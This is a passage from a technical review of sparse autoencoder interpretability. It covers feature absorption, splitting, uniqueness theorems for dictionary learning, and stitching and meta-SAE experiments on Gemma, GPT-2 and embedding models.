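*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in 36 dictionaries for a Gemma model. Instead of the ablation test used by Chanin and colleagues, it required another latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction, so the two papers' rates aren't directly comparable. In TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, the average rate across the 26 letters was 22–32% at an L0 between 20 and 40. No TopK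 dictionary with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%. Chanin and colleagues had also found more absorption in the wider and sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries.

The next table gives results from Zhang and colleagues for five of the dictionaries. Its absorption rates pool all words, so common letters count for more than in the averages above.

| Type | Width | L0 | Words absorbed | Parent fires when a child latent fires | Precision of parent latent |
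|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4k | 40 | 4% | 65% | 0.58 |
| TopK | 65k | 40 | 41% | 41% | 0.80 |
| TopK | 65k | 160 | 3% | 91% | 0.42 |
| TopK | 65k | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.16 |
| ReLU | 65k | 187 | 12% | 65% | 0.56 |

Raising L0 nearly eliminates absorption but makes latents less precise. At an L0 of 640, a letter's main latent fires on at least half the words for about nine different letters, so it hardly identifies a letter. At an L0 of 40, the latent is much more precise but misses many words. Chanin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Gemma Scope, where latents in sparse dictionaries had high precision and low recall, and those in dense dictionaries had the reverse. The best L0 also differed from letter to letter.

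A low absorption rate can also mean that the dictionary has no general latent. In the ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, Zhang and colleagues found that the supposed parent latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's words, and no other latent supplied the letter's direction on the rest. These dictionaries had low absorption rates because of this missing coverage, so the absorption rate is informative only alongside recall.

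### What the absorbing latents represent

Zhang and colleagues found that an absorbing latent usually does not represent a strict subset of its parent, as "short" does of "starts with S" in the toy case. In the TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main S latent missed 682 test words. Other latents absorbed 486 of them, and one of these latents accounted for 306. It fired on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with S. On words such as "stasis", where both latents could have fired, only the "st" latent did.

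The dictionaries contained 7,067 absorbing latents in total, and none fired mainly on words where its parent latent also fired. This is partly a matter of definition, because a word counts as absorbed only if the parent latent doesn't fire on it. More importantly, in the TopK dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the tokens that absorbing latents fired on didn't start with the letter. Absorption can therefore affect any two features that often occur together, as the toy experiments with an imperfect hierarchy also suggest.

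Zhang and colleagues also examined why the parent latent does not fire. In the toy case, the child's presence cancels the parent latent's input. In real TopK dictionaries that allow 20 active latents, the parent latent still received a positive input on these words in 85–96% of cases, but it did not fire because 20 or more other latents had larger inputs. Its input was rarely close to the cut-off. In dictionaries that allow 80 or more active latents, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900. That is still in the top 1–4% of all latents, so the encoder retains some trace of the parent feature even when the latent's output is zero.

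Absorption explained 50–71% of the misses in the sparser TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Misses also occur because the model itself represents some words' first letters weakly. For example, the dictionaries often missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", but other latents had absorbed only one of the 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly and the parent latent missed.

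### Why the exceptions are hard to find

Someone who finds the uppercase L latent can guess that a lowercase one exists. Absorption is harder to notice, because the latent labeled "starts with S" still looks like a detector for every S word. A reader can't tell from the labels that it fails to fire on "short", or that the "short" latent also represents the first letter. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that fires on 95% of S words but fails on an arbitrary 5%.

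A general latent can also have many exceptions. In the TopK dictionary with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter. Half of a letter's absorbed words were spread over 26 of them. Many responded to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". To collect every case of "starts with H", someone would have to include a latent whose obvious label is "home in several languages". Chanin and colleagues warn that the same problem could affect latents for bias or deceptive behaviour, where an auditor needs to know that a latent fires on every case.

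Zhang and colleagues showed that labelled examples are enough to reveal the exceptions, even without a probe. They counted a word as absorbed if the parent latents did not fire but another latent did, and that latent was active mainly on words with the same first letter. Across TopK dictionaries, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based one. But it still requires someone to have thought of the concept and labelled examples of it.

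Researchers have also tried to find absorption without labels. Two latents that both supply the parent's direction should have similar effects on later layers but never fire on the same token. A search for such pairs in Gemma 2 2B worked poorly. Some of the pairs seemed unrelated, and others fired together on a suitably written prompt. Latents for two different single words can also pass the test, since they never fire on the same token. Convincing and unconvincing pairs had similar scores, so no cut-off could separate them. The search also uses a second dictionary to measure the effects, and in theory it fails if that dictionary has absorbed the same features.

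Nearly all these measurements concern first letters, which may be an extreme case, since almost any latent for a particular word could absorb the feature for that word's first letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. It reports full absorption, where the main latents do not activate, separately from an average that includes partial cases. To measure absorption for a concept such as deception, researchers would first have to agree on which examples to label as deception.

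### A boundary for a different kind of absorption

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for almost the opposite of the pattern seen with "short", where a specific latent partly replaced a general one. In *HiPACE*'s sense, a dictionary has a single general latent for a family of concepts, such as fruit, instead of separate latents for apple, banana and pear, and the reconstruction loses the details that distinguish them.

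The comparison of losses given earlier yields an exact boundary between the two ways of describing a family. With k children present, separate child latents have a total loss of λk and a lone parent latent has a loss of λ + α²k, where α is the size of each child's distinguishing part. The two are equal at

λc = α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and four children present, the boundary λc is 0.25 × 4/3, or about 0.33. At a penalty of 0.3, the child latents have a loss of 1.2 and the parent latent has a loss of 1.3, so separate child latents are better. At 0.4, the losses are 1.6 and 1.4, so the parent latent alone is better. As more children occur together, λc falls towards α², which is 0.25 here.

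There is no boundary when only one child is present, as in the toy case of Chanin and colleagues, yet the kind of absorption they describe lowers the loss at any positive penalty. The formula therefore can't be used to choose a penalty that would avoid gaps like the one at "short". *HiPACE* acknowledges this limit and applies its theorem only to whether a dictionary has a latent along the parent direction, not to whether latents fail to fire on some of their cases.

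*HiPACE* reports a synthetic test with 20,000 inputs for each of 30 combinations of family size and α². The test calculated the loss of both strategies on every input and recorded the penalty at which the parent latent gave the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more children. This penalty was within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 combinations, with a median error of 2.6%. The calculation involved no training, so it mainly confirms that the formula still works when the number of children varies from input to input. Trained TopK dictionaries are a harder test, and they matched the prediction to within one step of the latent budget in 12 of 16 combinations. All four failures involved families of 16 children, where the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's distinguishing parts.

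The evidence from a real language model is less direct. For Pythia-160M, the researchers preregistered a prediction that families with a higher boundary would show less absorption, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The result was +0.41, which they traced largely to the effect of family size on their measure. They then devised a new measure based on how closely the dictionary's directions matched the parent concept compared with its children. They fixed this measure before testing it on new families, and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these results. Because the correlations held in new families, they are evidence of hierarchical structure in the dictionaries. But the researchers had chosen a different version of the measure for each layer, and TopK dictionaries have no λ, so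 the test could check only the order of the families, not where the boundary lies.

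## The view that a finite list of features exists

Splitting and absorption are compatible with a network having a definitive list of features. In toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues, the data had exactly four true features, and the dictionary still absorbed one of them. Someone who believes in a list can therefore treat both effects as faults in the dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues proposed a version of this view when they first described splitting. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters with nearly the same direction, because they affect the model's output in similar ways. Several features might fire on full stops in different contexts, and all of them would raise the probability of a space followed by a capital letter. A narrow dictionary has too few latents to represent every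 feature in a cluster separately, so it has a single, less specific latent that fires in roughly the same contexts.

If this conjecture is right, choosing the wrong dictionary width does little harm, because a narrow dictionary summarizes the true features and a wider one gives more detail. But Bricken and colleagues did not commit to it. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They also suggested that some features might be continuous families that can't be uniquely described by a finite number of directions, which would explain why splitting continued as their dictionaries grew. In that case, they wrote, the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question.

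An unlimited dictionary causes a separate problem. Dorrell showed that if the dictionary has no limit, the best one under a sparsity penalty can have one latent per data point. It is then just a list of the data, and we learn nothing from it about the network's features. A defensible version of the view needs some limit on the dictionary, and mathematicians had worked out what such limits can achieve well before anyone applied dictionaries to language models.

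### When sparse data have only one dictionary

Suppose that every data point combines at most k of m fixed directions. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer proved that, given enough varied data, any dictionary of m entries that reconstructs every point exactly, using at most k entries at a time, must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale. The proof requires that no two different combinations of k or fewer of the true directions produce the same data point. An earlier proof by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein required the other dictionary to meet this condition too.

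When k = 1, every data point lies along one of m lines, so a dictionary with m entries has to put one entry on each line. When k = 2, the data points lie on planes. For example, texts about tennis in Arabic fill one plane and texts about tennis in French fill another, and the two planes cross along the "tennis" direction. Any dictionary that rebuilds both planes with two entries at a time, without using extra entries for either, has to contain that direction.

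One version of the theorem guarantees this result given k + 1 random samples of every possible combination of k features. With 1,000 features and ten present at a time, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ samples. Hillar and Sommer thought this number could be reduced, but no real dataset covers every combination of ten features.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxed several of the conditions. It allowed for noise, and showed that the error in the recovered directions grows only in proportion to the noise. It also showed that the data need not include every combination of features, as long as each feature is the only one common to all the combinations that contain it. For example, suppose 1,024 features are arranged in a 32-by-32 grid, and every data point combines the features of one row or one column. Each feature is the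 only one that its row and column share, so 64 combinations are enough, though the theorem still requires more than 10⁶⁰ samples of each.

In the same example, a dictionary with 100 entries too many must still contain at least 924 of the 1,024 true directions, so most of the list can still be recovered if its length is slightly overestimated. But Garfinkle and Hillar point out that the dictionary's size always needs some upper bound, because otherwise the dictionary could have one entry per data point.

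### The atomic theory

The older theorems compare dictionaries of a known size, whereas nobody knows how many features a language model has. Peng and colleagues set out to cover that situation, starting from one postulate:

f(x) = Az(x)

This is the linear representation hypothesis in compact form, with an exact equality instead of an approximate one. Here f(x) is the activation vector for a text x, the columns of A are the directions of M features, and z(x) contains the features' strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero on any text. The directions must also differ enough that the strengths can be recovered from the activation.

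Their uniqueness theorem needs two definitions. The strengths are *rich* if every combination of K features occurs, with strengths so varied that a finite number of lower-dimensional slices can't contain them. For "in Arabic" and "about tennis", the texts would have to spread out over the plane of the two directions instead of falling on a few lines within it. A rival dictionary, with m latents and at most k active on any text, is *efficient* if it meets at least one of these conditions:

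- m = M and k = K
- k is less than K
- m is less than M and k is less than 2K

Theorem 1 states that if the strengths are rich, any efficient dictionary that describes every activation exactly is the true one, up to the order of its entries. Suppose a model has a million features, with at most 50 present in any text. Every exact dictionary then needs at least 50 latents on some text, and one with only 999,999 latents in total needs at least 100. A further theorem gives a higher minimum for dictionaries that are smaller still. If activations have 4,096 numbers, then for almost any arrangement of the directions, an exact dictionary with 10% fewer latents than the true list needs at least 411 on some text.

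Because richness implies infinitely many possible activations, it also rules out the dictionary with one latent per data point. But Theorem 1 doesn't rule out dictionaries longer than the true list. Someone could add a redundant latent for "tennis in Arabic" to the million true features and still describe every activation exactly with 50 latents at a time. The true list is unique only among dictionaries without redundant latents like this one.

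Peng and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with an example about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", which needs one dictionary entry instead of two and describes the scene in one word instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to use both. If the two dictionary entries were "tree" and "sidewalk" instead, one word would be enough to describe the lone tree.

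The example is less decisive than it looks. If the tree and sidewalk appear together on nine days out of ten and the tree appears alone on the tenth, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" need an average of 1.1 words a day, while "tree" and "sidewalk" need 1.9. A penalty on the average number of words would therefore favour the invented ones. They are ruled out because they can't describe a sidewalk without a tree, since descriptions can add entries but not subtract them. The theorems also set a fixed limit on the length of each description and don't reward using fewer words than the limit allows, whereas training an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty does.

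### Dictionaries shorter than the list

Real dictionaries are probably much shorter than any true list, and they reconstruct activations imperfectly. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns such dictionaries. If a dictionary has m latents, allows K of them to be active and comes reasonably close to the lowest possible error, it contains every feature whose frequency is at least

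C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all the features after the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. If the features after the thousandth had a combined frequency of 2%, and C were 1, a dictionary of 1,000 latents would recover every feature present in at least 2% of texts. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the recovered part of the list extends to rarer features. For each recovered feature, some latent has nearly the right direction and fires on nearly the right texts.

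The proof uses the crossing planes described above. It shows that for any common combination of features, some set of K latents must span nearly the same space as those features, and then finds single features where these spaces intersect. This works only if each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others, because no amount of data could separate two features that always appeared together.

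This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding in Claude 3 Sonnet that a concept's frequency is linked to its chance of having a latent. The atomic theory puts both broad and narrow features on the list, so a wide enough dictionary should have latents for both. Bricken and colleagues instead conjectured that the true features are narrower than the latents of a small dictionary, so latents should keep becoming more specific as the dictionary widens.

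Parents and children break the condition for Theorem 2, because a child never occurs without its parent. Theorem 3 covers families with one parent and two children, in which the parent always occurs with exactly one of the children. For sufficiently common families, it guarantees a latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child. It doesn't guarantee their directions. If p and c are the directions of a parent and child with strengths z₁ and z₂, then for any λ of zero or more,

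z₁p + z₂c = (z₁ + λz₂)p + z₂(c − λp)

The latents on the right fire on the same texts as those on the left, but the child has a different direction. Peng and colleagues accept that the directions on the list are not strictly unique in such families, although the set of texts on which each latent fires is unique.

The same equation describes absorption when λ is negative. At λ = −1, the child's direction becomes c + p and the parent latent's value becomes z₁ − z₂. That value is zero when the two strengths are equal, as they were in the toy data of Chanin and colleagues. Theorem 3 excludes this by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. If the parent has a strength of 0.4 and the child 0.8, the absorbing dictionary would need a value of −0.4 for the parent latent, but latents can't be negative.

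The theorem doesn't contradict Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't keep both "dog" and "labrador" whole, because the two results are about different training objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes total strength, so merging latents lowers the penalty. The objective in Theorem 3 provides K slots with no penalty for using them, so leaving one empty has no benefit. TopK autoencoders resemble the dictionaries in Theorem 3 only if the researcher sets k high enough. Peng and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, a proof checker, so the remaining doubt is whether real networks satisfy the assumptions.

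### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from these theorems. Many latents in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones, dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents, and sufficiently wide dictionaries should recover parents along with their children. They tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models convert a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on the vectors for about 90 million texts.

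For the first test, Peng and colleagues paired latents from two dictionaries when the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, using each latent only once. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a partner at every larger width. In the original dictionaries, the limit on active latents, k, rose from 32 to 128 as width increased, so they also retrained three of the narrower dictionaries with k fixed at 128.

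| Width | Original k | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

About 70% of the latents at a width of 4,096 had partners in all five wider dictionaries. In the original Gemini dictionaries, the number of persistent latents rose from 303 at the narrowest width in the table to 15,881 at the widest, as the recovery principle predicts. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. Training with different random seeds hardly changed the share of latents that persisted.

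These figures are evidence against the idea that every latent splits whenever a dictionary grows. But a cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold for telling persistence from splitting. In the earlier base64 example, each of the two split latents has a cosine of 0.89 with the broad latent it partly replaces, so the test would count "base64" as persistent even though no remaining latent fires on all base64 text. Comparing when latents fire is a better check. With a required correlation of 0.7, it counted 60% of latents as persistent for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron at a width of 4,096. Even this check can miss absorption, since a rare latent that stops firing on a fifth of its cases but is otherwise unchanged still has a correlation of about 0.9 with the original.

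The second test compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between any two of these dictionaries, 26–59% of latents had partners. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, gave at most 15% and usually about 1%. PCA is a weak baseline here because its directions depend heavily on which features vary together in the data. A stricter count, which excluded any latent with more than one possible partner, gives better support. This exclusion should remove many split latents, and the shared portion was still 25–57%.

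For the third test, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single latent that detected it best and measured its F1 score on separate examples. The average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of every hierarchy. Some parents also disappeared at medium widths and returned at larger ones. The next table shows the recall of the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a", grouped by their first two letters.

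| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead. At the largest width, the dictionary had both these specific latents and a general one that fired on nearly every word.

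The parent's return in the widest dictionary is the most striking result in the paper, because accounts in which splitting continues indefinitely do not explain it. However, k was four times as high in that dictionary as in the one that lost the parent. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries a k of 128 too, the parent no longer disappeared, so its return is not evidence for an effect of width alone. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with the lower absorption rates that Zhang and colleagues measured at higher L0.

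The rise in F1 scores may also come from having more candidates for the best latent. The widest dictionary has 256 times as many as the narrowest, which would help even if many of them were arbitrary. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Comparing the trained dictionaries with random ones of the same widths would show how much of the improvement comes from the number of candidates.

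Peng and colleagues also searched the widest Gemini dictionary, without using labels, for pairs of parent and child latents, and found 114,762. In one chain, a latent for food led to one for potatoes and then one for hash browns. To qualify, the parent had to fire on roughly 70% or more of the texts that activated the child. The dictionary has broad and narrow latents that fire together, but a parent could miss more than a quarter of its child's texts and still qualify.

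### The latents that have no match

In the embedding models, three in ten latents at a width of 4,096 did not persist, and more than half did not at 32,768. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data to see how many latents would persist if a true list of features existed. Each input combined exactly eight features from a fixed list of 3,072 or 4,096. With k set correctly to eight, over 90% of latents on average kept a partner that fired on similar inputs at every larger width, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Persistence was much lower in the embedding models, so either their dictionaries are poorly matched to the features or part of the activity doesn't come from a list of this kind.

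Peng and colleagues favour the first explanation. They propose that many latents in small dictionaries are "molecules", or mixtures of several true features that tend to occur together. For example, a parent feature "pet" might have the children "cat" and "dog". If the dictionary has only one latent for this family, the best latent points mostly along "pet", with a little of "cat" and "dog", and fires on every pet. With two latents, the best choices are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately if it allows two of them to be active at once.

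The same idea could explain why some latents respond to loosely related things. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fired on the word "transform" and also on questions about the Transformers film franchise. Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from those of 17 latents in the 131,072-latent dictionary. The largest contributors included separate latents for the word, the franchise, electrical transformers and the general idea of change.

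This analysis treats the latents of the widest dictionary as true features, though Peng and colleagues describe them only as stand-ins. A still wider dictionary might divide them again, and other researchers have broken the latents of large dictionaries into parts. The molecular account does make the falsifiable prediction that related latents should stop sharing a direction once the dictionary is wide enough. Among the latents for "a" and for two-letter beginnings such as "ab", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072. But k doubled between these two dictionaries, so this result can't separate the effect of width from that of k either.

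Some mixtures may also be real features. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics. The sparsity penalty could have produced these from two separate features, "the" and "physics". But a model that represented the two separately could only add their predictions together, favouring words that follow "the" and words that are common in physics. With a feature for the combination, it could make sharper predictions about the nouns that follow "the" in physics. Bricken and colleagues believed the model does this to some extent. If so, "the in physics" belongs on the list, even though a person would see it as a compound.

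### Whether real networks meet the assumptions

Richness is the least realistic of the assumptions behind Theorem 1. It requires every combination of K features to occur, but any text about a labrador is also about a dog, and many features exclude one another. The recovery principle requires less than richness, and Theorem 3 extends it to simple families. No comparable result covers the deeper and overlapping hierarchies that Peng and colleagues found in their dictionaries.

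The postulate also requires every activation to have an exact sparse description. Theorem 2 allows for errors that arise because the dictionary is too short, but not for activity that no list of sparse features would explain. About 19% of the variation in Gemma 2 9B seems to stay unexplained however wide the autoencoder is. Some or all of this may be activity of that kind, though a weak encoder could account for some of it. In theoretical models reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the layer width needed to read features with a single linear map grows nearly with the square of the number of features present. For a method that searches for the sparsest description, the width needed grows only about in proportion to that number. A true list of features could therefore exist even if an autoencoder's simple encoder can't read them accurately.

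Choosing k is difficult in practice. The theorems assume that k equals K, and the proofs for short dictionaries assume that exactly K features are present in every text, whether a single word or a long passage. Peng and colleagues answer this objection in part with their artificial data, where a k somewhat different from the true value still gave good results. When k was far too low, latents kept similar directions in larger dictionaries but no longer fired on the same inputs. Nobody knows K in a real model, and Peng and colleagues leave the problem of telling when k is right for further work.

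They also respond to Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that some features form continuous families. They show that a few ordinary latents, such as twelve for the months, can reproduce the circular arrangement of the days of the year. Such shapes are therefore compatible with a finite list of features, though this doesn't show that the network builds them from one.

They tested only embedding models. They do not resolve this limitation, but suggest testing the internal layers of language models next. An embedding summarises a whole text and is the model's final output, so the tests provide no evidence about the token-by-token activity inside a chatbot, or about whether a model uses the matched directions in later computation.

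Finally, a list can be finite and still be too long to recover. If the frequency of the nth most common feature is proportional to 1/n², the number of features that Theorem 2 guarantees a dictionary will recover grows with the square root of its width, so a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many. If frequencies fall more slowly than 1/n, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak, and their dictionaries for artificial data recovered far more features than it guarantees. But the artificial data had at most 4,096 features, and the widest dictionary had an entry for each one. In a language model, the last features to be recovered would be those that seldom occur in the training text, and the theory doesn't estimate how many there are.

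## The view that no list is privileged

Some researchers doubt that there is a single list to recover. On their view, a dictionary describes the network's activity at a level of detail that the researcher picks, much as a map can accurately show regions, counties or parishes. A narrow dictionary might have one latent for weekdays, while a wide one might have a latent for each day, and these researchers think nothing in the network makes either the right choice. A dictionary can still be wrong on this view if it misdescribes the network's activity.

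The main evidence comes from Leask and colleagues, who set out the three requirements for a canonical list. They tested completeness by moving latents from one dictionary into another, and they tested atomicity by breaking latents into parts.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

A dictionary's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each latent, so a researcher can add a term from another dictionary trained on the same layer. Leask and colleagues call this stitching, and it works as follows:

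1. Take one latent from a wider dictionary and add its term to the narrower dictionary's reconstruction.
2. Measure the error over many inputs. If it falls, the latent is novel, meaning that it supplies information the narrower dictionary lacks. If it rises, the latent overlaps with what is already there.
3. Add all the novel latents to the narrower dictionary.
4. Group the overlapping latents with their counterparts in the narrower dictionary, and swap each group for its counterparts.

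Overlap raises the error because the reconstruction includes the same information twice. If an input contains the direction for the word "with" at strength 1, a "with" latent from either dictionary can reconstruct it exactly. Using both gives a strength of 2 and a squared error of 1.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower dictionary was below a threshold. The threshold was 0.7 for their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had 16,384 and 32,768 latents for a layer of Gemma 2 2B. They chose these values based on where added latents mostly stopped helping. An earlier account of the method, *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), describes the choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary.

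Of the 1,536 latents in the wider GPT-2 dictionary, 657 counted as novel compared with the dictionary of 768 latents. Adding all 657 to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of these novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the narrower dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's average error is 2.70 when this latent is inactive and 3.29 when it is active. In the wider dictionary, the error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Two dictionaries of the same width differ much less, with 94% of latents above the similarity threshold, so most of the novelty comes from the extra width.

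The swaps almost always lowered L0, because the wider dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. Most swaps raised the error when made individually, but they lowered it on average once the novel latents had been added. By alternating the two steps, Leask and colleagues turned the 768-latent dictionary into the 1,536-latent one, and continued up to 12,288 latents. The transition was gradual, and no width in this range stood out as a natural stopping point.

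These results show that the narrower dictionaries are incomplete, which people who believe in a finite list already expect. Stitching can't rule out a complete dictionary, because it compares only dictionaries that people have already trained.

Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from dictionaries of several widths and retrained the decoder. A combined dictionary of 40,214 latents had a lower error than an ordinary one of 98,304. The comparison is uneven because the combined dictionaries use many more latents per input. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Still, as a reader of their post observed, any single width splits some concepts too finely while lacking rarer ones, so the most useful dictionary may draw on several widths.

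### Colours and shapes

Some latents in the wider dictionaries resembled two or more latents in a narrower one, as Bricken and colleagues had also seen. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example from Smith, in which an imaginary network represents coloured shapes. The network uses one direction for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes, and every input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary can have a latent for each colour and each shape, or a latent for each combination, such as "blue square".

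| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Squared error | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The last column assumes perpendicular directions of length 1 and a strength of 1 for every colour and shape. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.40 for the six basic latents and 0.28 for the nine combined ones. A dictionary with room for nine latents therefore has the lowest loss without any latent for "blue". With ten colours and ten shapes, the basic dictionary would need 20 latents and the combined one 100.

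Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the second would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately. It would also fail on new combinations. If the training data contained no blue squares, the second dictionary would have no latent for them, while the basic dictionary could reconstruct a blue square from "blue" and "square".

The example supports the no-list view less than it seems to. It stipulates that the network has six features, so the nine-latent dictionary describes the network incorrectly. The result also depends on the features having equal strengths. Suppose the colour has a strength of 1 and the shape a strength of 0.5. A "blue square" latent does best by reconstructing both at 0.75, which leaves a squared error of 0.125 and brings the loss to about 0.34, compared with 0.30 for the basic latents. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues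 assumes that strengths vary widely, which helps to rule out combined latents. Researchers could measure how much strengths vary in a real network.

### Taking latents apart

To look for combinations in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of the first. Each direction was one training example, and the network's activations were not used. They applied the meta-SAE to their GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents and gave it 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, with an average of four active for each latent. Because there were about 21 times as many latents as meta-latents, the meta-SAE had to learn directions that many latents share.

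In their best-known example, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and a few others. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), gives the full decomposition:

Einstein ≈ 0.31 × science + 0.30 × prominent figures + 0.25 × astronomy + 0.21 × German + 0.20 × electricity and energy + 0.19 × words starting with a capital E

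Their explanation is that a model processing Einstein's name probably also represents physicists, Germans and celebrities. These features always occur with Einstein, so the sparsest description is a single latent that includes all of them. This resembles absorption, where the latent for "short" also contained the direction for words starting with S. Someone who believes in a finite list could therefore read the decomposition as a sign that the Einstein latent has absorbed several general features, and hope that a better dictionary would separate them.

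The meta-latents explain 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving almost half unexplained. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that Einstein is more than the sum of these parts, and that the remainder might be unique to Einstein or might divide further. To test whether the parts make sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the parts are relevant, but it is an easy test of whether they are sufficient, because "German", "science" and "famous" would separate Einstein from four random latents but not from Max Planck.

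The meta-latents that make up a wide dictionary's latents are much like the latents of a narrow dictionary. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from ordinary dictionaries of 768 to 6,144 latents, and retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. In a separate meta-SAE trained on all eight GPT-2 dictionaries, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues followed a latent for the word "talk" that split into seven in the next wider dictionary. The original latent had a single meta-latent, for talking. One of the seven, for "talk" as a noun, combined this meta-latent with one for verbs used as nouns. Another, for "talk" at the start of a sentence, combined it with one for imperatives.

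Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are compositions of latents in narrow ones, but the composition can also be read in reverse. Their narrowest GPT-2 dictionary has one latent for weekdays, and Bussmann and Leask found that its direction is close to the average of the separate day latents in the 49,152-latent dictionary. Monday could be "weekday" plus something particular to Monday, or "weekday" could be a blend of the days, and directions alone can't show which units the network uses. Peng and colleagues chose the second kind of reading when they called the latents of small dictionaries molecules.

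Changing the parts and observing the model's behaviour gives more direct evidence. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Small's "Tokyo" latent with its "Paris" latent, and the model then favoured France, French, Europe and the euro as completions for sentences about Tokyo. Meta-latents let them make a narrower change, removing three of Tokyo's (city references, names starting with T, and Japan) and adding one of Paris's (features of words in Romance languages). The model then favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

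However, the edit also shrank the gap in log-probability between Japan and France from 5.8 to 1.0, so Japan remained the most likely answer only by a small margin. Adding a meta-latent for the letters "us" could make the model place Tokyo in France, which Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues found hard to explain. They worked with only three cities and searched all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents, so some of the edits may have succeeded by chance.

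Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues don't claim that meta-latents, the parts into which a meta-SAE breaks latents, are the true atoms. They would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary dictionary of the same size, and they point out that a meta-SAE as wide as the original dictionary would learn the same latents again. The researcher also has to choose the width of the meta-SAE.

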